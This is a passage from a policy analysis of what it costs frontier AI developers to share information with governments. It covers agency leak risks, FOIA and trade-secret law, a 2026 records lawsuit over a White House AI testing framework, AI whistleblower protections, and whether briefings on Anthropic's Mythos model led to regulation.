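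An unpublished test result about a publicly traded company could be useful in the same way. The SEC also alleged that Oleksandr Ieremenko, the hacker in the EDGAR case, had earlier broken into newswire services, the private firms that distribute company announcements. Even if the companies had given the government nothing, he could still have stolen their earnings figures from those firms.

The three intrusions therefore did fairly little known damage to the companies whose data the agencies held. No competitor is known to have used a company's secrets, but that is only weak evidence of safety, since a rival or foreign state that used them would have good reason to keep quiet.

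### Insiders, other agencies and courts

People whose jobs give them access to information can leak it without breaking in. A developer's own employees may also pass information to officials or the press. According to NPR's *DOGE assigns staffers to work at agency*, whistleblower Daniel Berulis alleged in 2025 that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, might have removed sensitive data from the National Labor Relations Board, an independent US agency that handles disputes between employers and workers. He had seen data leave the agency's case system, which holds trade secrets of companies under investigation, followed by a large spike in outgoing traffic. The agency denied giving DOGE access and said its own investigation had found no breach.

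The allegation remains disputed, and NPR did not report that any secret had reached a competitor. But NPR noted that Elon Musk, who in practice led DOGE, ran companies with cases before the agency, as did his competitors. Musk's xAI is also a frontier developer. If the owner of one AI company had similar influence over a body that tests models, the other companies would reasonably worry that he could see their information, even without a break-in.

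Sharing between agencies increases the number of people who could leak a report. Under the executive order, those involved in designing the framework include the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department and CISA, whose chemical-security tool the intruder entered in 2024. They may not all see every model. The order requires appropriate protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider risk, but leaves the details to the framework.

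Tighter secrecy can limit some of this exposure. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI, as a civilian agency, had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers, but that analysts expected this to become unlikely as security agencies gained control. Developers would then have less reason to fear official publication. However, CAISI was still coordinating with other agencies, so information could still spread within the government.

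Some of the information also goes outside the government. Under the order, officials and developers together choose trusted partners, who receive early access to covered models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the partners would be, or whether any foreign government could qualify. A developer might have given some of these partners early access anyway, so the added risk comes mainly from partners the developer would not have chosen itself.

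Legislators can ask for information as well. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration how officials decide that a frontier model is dangerous enough to restrict (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Their questions were about policy rather than company secrets, but a committee that doubted a particular decision could go on to ask for the test results behind it. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US public-records law, states that it does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Constitution also protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they reveal in legislative proceedings.

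Courts can require disclosure during a lawsuit, usually with a protective order that limits who may read the documents. A person suing a developer can often demand the company's own records, whether or not a government also has them. A report to a government adds to those records a dated statement of what the company knew. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that written records of a model's risks could later help a plaintiff prove negligence. That may worry a company more than weak security at an agency.

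### Leaks from developers and their partners

Developers leak too, and some leaks have included model weights. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a version of an older model. Both leaks came from outsiders the developers had trusted with a copy.

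Information has also been stolen from AI developers themselves. A hacker read internal messages at OpenAI in early 2023 and took details about its technology, though the *New York Times*, which reported the breach in 2024, said the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing infrastructure, and a jury later convicted him.

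These examples suggest that a developer should consider the risk a government copy adds, since the information may leak even if the company tells officials nothing. They also suggest that a trusted partner can be as dangerous as an agency. They don't show that governments are safer than companies, because developers hold far more AI secrets than governments do and so have more opportunities to lose them.

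### What confidentiality law protects

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), US federal agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a company or another person. For decades, when a company had been required to submit information, courts usually asked whether releasing it would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for individual shops' food stamp revenue.

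The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private, but did not decide whether that promise is always necessary. A developer can now protect an unpublished test result without proving that a rival would profit from it, which helps with results that are embarrassing but have little commercial value. Protecting a result would be harder if the developer had already published it in a system card.

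Even when Exemption 4 covers a record, FOIA has since 2016 required the agency to foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects before withholding it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which partly restored the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court had removed. Exemption 4 may also fail to cover the government's own findings. If the Commerce Department's testing unit writes up its findings from examining a model, a requester could argue that the unit created this information rather than obtaining it from the developer. Other exemptions might still apply, but they protect the government's interests, and the developer can't count on officials to invoke them.

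A separate law, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. Officials who break it face up to a year in prison and must be fired. The law probably deters carelessness more than it deters anonymous leaks, because prosecutors first have to find the source.

SB 53's exemption from California's public-records law also covers employees' reports. Officials may still send incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. They must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security before doing so, but the law does not require the developer's consent. Once a report reaches a federal agency, people can request it under FOIA, and the developer has to rely on FOIA's exemptions instead of California's.

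Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in enforcing the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule addresses a problem that the chemical-security breach exposed, since an intruder can't steal files that an agency has destroyed. Article 78 still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's public-access law also allows the release of commercially sensitive documents when there is an overriding public interest.

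These confidentiality laws are most useful against journalists, competitors and campaigners who ask for records, because officials can lawfully refuse their requests. The laws don't prevent theft, and attackers stole companies' documents from EMA even though it had a duty to keep them confidential.

### The records suit over the White House framework

A lawsuit filed in September 2026 is testing how far these protections extend to AI. The administration had finished the voluntary testing framework in early August but would not publish it. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, had already objected that people could not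 get the benchmark's criteria or results through records requests. Hickok accepted that classifying the benchmark would stop adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, but argued that this degree of secrecy did not leave enough oversight.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The group wanted information about the government's AI framework, its legal authority and the companies taking part, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), which states the group's case. Allen argues that officials now decide, without public oversight, which AI products reach the market and who may use them. A White House spokesperson replied that the government would not broadcast information to everyone merely because it was unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations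 Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to release all non-exempt records by 30 September, with an index explaining anything they withheld. The parties reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a summary of the government's letter of 30 October, says that officials withheld all 30 records, totalling 60 pages. The records included the seven-page framework itself and a seven-page draft executive order.

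The other 28 records, which bear most directly on developers, are emails and a letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government said it drew these names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. It claimed Exemption 4 as well as the exemptions for national security and for information protected by other statutes. A court might have to decide whether a list of approved partners is still the companies' information or has become the government's own decision. If the court rejected the Exemption 4 claim, the government could still rely on the other two.

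So far, the agencies have refused to release information that came from developers, even under legal pressure. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions in the documents it reviewed. The administration also has its own reasons for secrecy, so the case is weaker evidence of what officials would do with a document they wanted the public to see, such as a test result that supported restrictions on a company they were already fighting.

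### The expected cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agency has a 2% chance each year of leaking what a developer has given it. If the agency holds test results whose exposure would cost the developer $50 million, the expected cost is 2% of that, or $1 million a year. If it holds training secrets whose exposure would cost $5 billion, the expected cost is $100 million a year.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of agencies that hold the information and the number of years they keep it. The table assumes that each agency's risk is independent and that the information keeps its full value.

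| Who holds the information | Chance of at least one leak | Expected cost: test results ($50 million) | Expected cost: training secrets ($5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency for one year | 2% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Five agencies for one year | 9.6% | $4.8 million | $480 million |
| One agency for ten years | 18.3% | $9.1 million | $915 million |

The assumption that leaks are independent may not hold, because several agencies may use the same vulnerable software. Test results also lose value as models age. If the harm from a leak halved every year, the expected cost of leaving the results with one agency indefinitely would be about $2 million, compared with $9.1 million in the table.

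The risk added by sharing results also depends on the developer's own security. If the company already has a 5% yearly chance of leaking the results itself, sharing them with one agency raises the total chance to 6.9%. That increase of 1.9 percentage points adds $950,000 a year in expected losses. Under these assumptions, the leak risk costs more than five times as much as the reporting, which would take 333 hours and cost about $170,000 at $500 an hour. If rivals could learn little from the results and a leak would cost only $5 million, sharing would add $95,000 a year.

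Better security can reduce the 2%, and secure channels between developers and officials might help. But for an agency holding the $5 billion secrets, the chance of a leak would have to fall to 0.02% a year, or one in 5,000, to bring the expected cost down to $1 million a year. Few developers could verify that their own systems were that secure, let alone a government's. It would usually be easier to leave the secrets out of the report, or to let officials test the model on the company's servers.

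## What do whistleblower channels cost a developer?

A developer can keep its training secrets out of the reports it writes, but it has less control over what its employees disclose. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson et al., 2025) distinguishes between concerns that employees raise inside the company, report to a government body, or take to the press or the public. A wider audience makes a concern harder for the company to ignore, but it also gives the company less control over what is revealed.

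### Binding force and leakage

A whistleblower mechanism is probably cheap to run, as the advocate of openness argued in the 2024 LessWrong exchange. If a company received 50 internal reports a year and spent 40 hours on each, at $500 an hour, the work would cost $1 million a year. An internal report also exposes little, because the managers, lawyers or directors who receive it can already see most of the company's secrets. But those people may have made the decision the employee objects to, and outsiders can't tell whether they investigated the complaint or suppressed it.

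Officials don't have that conflict of interest, but the employee decides what they see. The employee may pick documents that support one side of an argument, or report before the company has finished checking. Whistleblower laws usually require only a reasonable belief in the allegation, so they protect honest mistakes. A company may therefore spend weeks answering an allegation that turns out to be wrong.

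A developer could lose control of sensitive information through an external report even if the officials who receive it can't require the developer to change anything. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that the state's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

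Internal channels keep information inside the company only if employees trust them. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers reports that almost all of them tried an official channel before approaching the media or legislators. About three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards for reporting securities violations had first raised the problem at work. Both groups include only people who eventually went outside the company, so they don't show how many concerns internal channels resolved. But they suggest that a company that ignores an internal report often faces an external one later.

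### What California law protects

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority to deal with it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred.

Many AI dangers arise without anyone breaking a law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company whose tests show that, with a little jailbreaking, its model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the company released the model anyway and an employee told officials, section 1102.5 would protect the employee only if the release violated some law or regulation. The section also doesn't cover contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming and safety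 evaluations.

SB 53 narrowed this gap by making some of a developer's safety promises legally binding, so section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports that a large developer has ignored its own published framework or made materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also added section 1107.1, which protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

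This second protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. An employee may struggle to judge whether a new kind of risk would reach the law's 50-person or $1 billion threshold. These limits reduce the number of reports a developer is likely to face, but they also deter some employees with serious concerns.

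Large developers must also run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. The process can't force the directors to act, but they will find it hard to claim later that they did not know. However, LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the channel, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

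The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is very little for a large developer. A lawsuit is a more serious threat. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can also grant a temporary injunction, which stays in force during an appeal. The developer might have to keep employing someone it no longer trusts, though it can still discipline that person for unrelated conduct.

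A developer with staff in Illinois or New York already faces a broader whistleblower rule than SB 53, with no 50-person threshold. According to LawAI, Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Wilson and colleagues note that New York's general law also covers serious public dangers.

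### European law and the federal bill

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Workers can also go straight to a public authority. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Transformer reports that the EU launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025.

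Like section 1102.5, the directive covers breaches of law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that ignores a serious danger may be breaking the law. The directive also protects contractors and former workers. It protects people who go public if an authority has failed to act in time or if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger. Of the laws now in force, it therefore takes the most control away from the developer. It is less clear how much it helps a researcher with a Californian employment contract.

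The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that the bill covers reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger", even if the company has broken no law. It would also override any contract that waived these rights. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their employer, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay.

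The bill also protects employees who report security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal model weights or algorithmic secrets. Such a report could help the developer prevent a far more damaging leak, although it would have to describe the weakness.

Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections to the bill's in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In late September Grassley tried to speed up his bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that a single objection can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

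| Law | Who can use it | Dangers that break no law | Going to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 (Labor Code 1107.1) | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | Not explicitly protected |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors and former workers | Not protected, but ignoring a systemic risk may itself be a breach | Protected under some conditions |
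| Proposed federal Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Protected if substantial and specific | Not protected |

Bullock and Arnold argue that whistleblower laws burden companies very little. The federal bill would not delay a product or prescribe any safety practice, and a company could comply by not retaliating against whistleblowers. They add that even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, including Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower protections. This is a good argument that the laws are easy to comply with. But Bullock and Arnold also expect whistleblowers to become a key source of information for the government, and a developer that fears these laws mostly fears what officials would do with that information.

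### Trade secrets in a confidential report

A whistleblower law that protected every disclosure would seriously harm developers. LawAI warns that under such a law, a company could obtain a competitor's model weights and algorithmic secrets by hiring someone who had access to them. American law reduces this danger by limiting who can receive a secret. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who gives the secret to a journalist or a rival can still be sued or prosecuted.

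The federal immunity leaves the same gap as section 1102.5. Suppose a safety researcher tells California's Attorney General about a catastrophic but lawful danger and includes details of the training method as evidence. SB 53 would bar the company from retaliating, but the researcher could not safely rely on the immunity because nobody had broken a law. A careful lawyer would probably advise leaving out the training details.

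In most cases the researcher could report a concern without revealing trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of substantial risk is not necessarily a trade secret, even if the method behind it is, and that few whistleblowers have ever revealed trade secrets. Their report supports the federal bill, and the small number of known cases is weak evidence because disclosures in confidential reports may never become public. Still, the claim fits the kinds of concern that AI employees have raised so far, such as a company releasing a model too early or misdescribing its tests, which an employee can explain without revealing how to build the model.

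### The Right to Warn letter and company policies

OpenAI once required departing employees to sign broad non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million when he refused to sign in 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and dropped them.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and to create an anonymous process for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other processes had failed.

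In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, distinguishes trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of information that companies call confidential. Employees would have to keep trade secrets out of ordinary public criticism, but could mention an internal discussion that revealed nothing about how a model works. In one of his examples, an employee reports a concern anonymously, gets no answer within 30 days, and then tells a reporter while disclosing as little confidential information as possible.

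Saunders also suggests a way to apply some outside pressure with little leakage. The independent organisation would keep the details secret but could announce that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. This would be hard to run well, because the company couldn't fully answer an accusation without revealing the details itself, and an organisation with poor judgement could damage a developer that had done nothing wrong.

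In October 2024 OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer criticised the policy for giving few specific guarantees and for routing reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy. Google and Meta did not answer when Transformer asked whether they would do the same. Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, told Transformer that an AI company he did not name had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over the group's campaign for published policies.

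Koch's group also wants companies to publish how often employees use their whistleblower channels and what happens to the reports. OpenAI had not agreed to this by December 2025. Such figures would cost little to collect and contain no technical secrets, but a company that reported many complaints might look worse than one whose employees were afraid to complain.

Surveys of AI employees offer only a little evidence so far. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey by Koch's organisation, without giving numbers, in which some employees did not know how to report a concern or feared the consequences. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Another thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more direct and structured channel. The survey can't show how common these views are, because people who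 distrust their employer may be more likely to answer it. The last answer still matters to a developer, because an employee with that view might leak to the press for lack of a better option.

### Two disputes in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

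In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX. He claims that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to the company's leaders on AI safety. Kim, who now leads the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that Elon Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately comment.

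Both people raised their concerns inside the company, but both disputes reached the press. Kim filed his suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could have been especially expensive. He argues in his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety made unlawful acts almost inevitable. He may have put it that way because section 1102.5 protects reports of illegality and SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job.

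No court had tested either account when these reports appeared, so neither case proves retaliation. But they show that a whistleblower dispute can harm a developer even if no official has received a report. A company with good grounds for a dismissal would still have to explain them in public, and a lawsuit could force it to hand over internal messages about safety.

Slow official procedures can make this worse. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing. The federal agency that handles retaliation complaints took nearly four years to investigate his complaint, and another three passed before he gave evidence. Ten more Boeing employees later went public with their concerns. Wilson and colleagues therefore want whistleblowers to be able to go to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days. A developer might prefer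 that too, since a quick ruling would limit how long it faced an unproven accusation.

### Evidence from other industries

The most direct evidence on internal channels is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. They studied more than a million internal reports by employees of US public companies, supplied by NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for employers. They compared how heavily employees used each company's system with the company's later legal troubles. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower total settlements over the next three years.

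For a company that would otherwise pay $50 million in settlements over three years, a 20.4% reduction would save $10.2 million, while a channel costing $1 million a year would cost $3 million. But Stubben and Welch found a correlation, and well-managed companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Installing a channel could therefore save much less, particularly if employees don't trust it.

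Public accusations are more expensive. In *Whistle-Blowing* (2010), Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal studied employees' allegations of financial misconduct. Over the five days around the announcement of an allegation, the accused company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market, and by 7.3% when the allegation was of earnings manipulation. Some of this loss comes from the misconduct itself, which investors might have discovered later anyway.

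Award programmes pay people to report to the government. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC had paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, or about $5 million each. Awards range from 10% to 30% of the money collected in a successful case, so the companies and people involved must have paid at least $7.3 billion. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% in other industries.

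Paid whistleblower programmes also deter fraud. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies newly exposed to the SEC's programme with companies that similar state laws already covered. The programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud in the first group by roughly 12% to 22%. This benefits investors and honest competitors, but leaves companies that would have got away with fraud worse off.

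The studies suggest that a well-used internal channel probably saves a company money, while an external one costs money to companies with something to hide. None of them calculates a company's total costs and benefits. The award figures also have little bearing on AI, because neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers awards. Even if California copied the SEC's formula, a 30% award on SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked.

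The result for internal channels should apply fairly well to AI developers, because an internal report stays among people who already know the company's secrets. The evidence on external channels is harder to apply, because the most damaging secret in an accounting fraud is usually the fraud itself, whereas a frontier developer also has legitimate secrets worth billions. If a channel to officials added a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking training secrets worth $5 billion, its expected cost to the developer would be $5 million a year. If employees passed on only test results, whose exposure would cost $50 million, the expected cost at the same chance of a leak would be $50,000 a year.

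Nobody knows how much a government channel changes the probability of a leak, and it could even lower it. An employee determined to warn someone can already copy files and send them to a journalist. A secure government channel would reduce leaks if it attracted people who would otherwise do that. Ganz and Koch add, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, that companies improve their internal channels when regulators take whistleblowing seriously, so fewer employees need to go outside the company. A developer is probably worst off when its employees distrust the internal channel and have never heard of the government one.

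## Does telling a government about dangers lead to safety regulation?

In the 2024 LessWrong exchange, the advocate of openness argued that a company that told a government about dangers mainly risked being regulated. In this view, officials who learned what people in the industry expect would take those dangers more seriously, and some would propose or support safety rules.

Whether a report persuades an official to support regulation depends on what the official already believed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that AI models will soon be able to shut down a large bank. A developer then reports a test result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The official's estimate should rise to about 36%, because the odds go from 1:9 to 5:9. If the official would support a new rule at 30%, the report has changed their position. An official who started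 at 2% would end at about 9% and still not support the rule, while one who started at 50% would have supported it without the report.

A developer's warning also has to be credible. Officials have good reason to believe it if it costs the developer sales, but less if it also advertises the product. A claim that a model can find security flaws as well as the world's best hackers may do both.

To show that a disclosure led to regulation, one would need evidence of three things:

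- officials acted after they received the information;
- they gave the information as a reason;
- they would not have acted on public events alone.

It is easy to check whether regulation followed a disclosure, but this proves little about whether the disclosure caused it, since governments have been working on AI policy all along. Officials' stated reasons are better evidence, but they may leave out a confidential report to protect the developer, or credit a dramatic warning for a plan they already had. The most important question is what officials would have done without the disclosure, which researchers can only estimate from the officials' earlier plans and from how soon they would have learned the same facts elsewhere.

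A disclosure may also bring a rule forward without making it more likely. If a rule costs a developer $5 million a year and the disclosure brings it forward by two years, the disclosure costs the developer $10 million, since it would have had to pay the later costs anyway.

### What Anthropic told officials and what it told the public

The strongest case for thinking that disclosure leads to regulation is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that testers had used to find critical software flaws. Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access* quotes a company official as saying that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the US government before the model's limited release. The briefings covered the model's full capabilities, for both attack and defence, and included staff of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's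 testing unit. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a co-founder confirmed on the record that the government had been told about the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026) reports that the NSA received access to it.

Anthropic announced Mythos publicly on 7 April 2026. It said the model was too dangerous for general release and set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million programme in which selected companies would use Mythos to strengthen their defences. Officials and the public learned about the model within a short time of each other, so it is hard to tell which disclosure had the larger effect.

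On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met Wall Street leaders in Washington, the Miami Herald reports. The private briefings probably led to this meeting, since the two officials could hardly have arranged it within hours of the announcement. They urged the banks to use Anthropic's model, Mythos, to find weaknesses in their own systems, but did not propose a rule for Anthropic.

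The public announcement added pressure that a confidential briefing could not have. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* describes a wave of concern among governments, banks and utility companies in the following month. These organisations could then ask officials what they were doing about the risk.

Later in April, Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of the leading AI companies. Gokmen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos throws White House AI strategy into ‘chaos’*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Vance was alarmed on the call after a White House briefing had heightened his concerns. He warned that models like Mythos could enable cyberattacks that local governments were unprepared for. The administration put Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in charge of the response and asked Anthropic to pause wider access to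 the model for operators of critical infrastructure. Gokmen does not identify who briefed the White House, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic's own account caused the alarm.

Anthropic kept briefing officials after the announcement. It met the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). The White House was already considering an executive order by then, so these briefings may have strengthened support for one but did not start the process.

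### The May testing agreements

On 5 May, four weeks after the announcement, CAISI said that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks directly. The agreements are voluntary, and experts from other agencies may take part in the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them.

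Gold connects the new agreements with Mythos, but the officials who announced them said the renegotiated deals reflected priorities in President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration had published that plan in July 2025, nine months before Mythos, and News Ghana describes the agreements as fulfilling a pledge from that month. Mythos may have led the companies and the Commerce Department to finish the agreements sooner, but the government had already decided to seek such testing.

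### The June order and the August framework

The case is stronger for the executive order. Discussing a possible order on television on 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said future models that might create vulnerabilities should be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that the White House was considering a vetting system for new models like Mythos. MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models* reports that he also said the order would likely apply first to Mythos.

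Other officials preferred a system that gave the government first access to new models without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The draft that reached Trump was closer to their view. Lee (2026) notes in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that developers could choose whether to share a model with the government for up to 90 days before release, and that the draft contained no penalties or licensing.

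Even that draft failed at first, when Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May, hours before it was due. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, had persuaded him in a last-minute call. Bessent, who feared that AI-led attacks could damage the banking system, was unhappy. He and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pushed Trump to sign a reduced version, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarises another *Wall Street Journal* report.

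Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the maximum period of government access fell from 90 days in the draft to 30 in the signed order, though some industry officials had asked for 14. The order's binding duties fall on federal agencies, which had to improve their own cyber defences, create a classified test of cyber capabilities and design the framework, which developers could decline to join. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the draft and the signed order ruled out mandatory licensing, despite earlier talk of an "FDA for AI".

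In the order, the White House argued that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" that require coordinated action. Its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to exploitation and cyberattacks by adversaries. Neither document mentions Anthropic or Mythos. But Raw Story reports that officials who spoke anonymously called the preview and staged rollout of Mythos the trigger for days of urgent calls, and that one described it as a "red flashing light".

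The agencies had 60 days to design the framework, and on 3 August the White House said it was complete. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that it covers tests of offensive cyber capabilities and is voluntary for companies. The framework was not published, so outsiders could not check whether it mentioned Mythos or how far it went beyond the order. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that officials had also not disclosed when companies would start using it.

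### Would officials have acted anyway?

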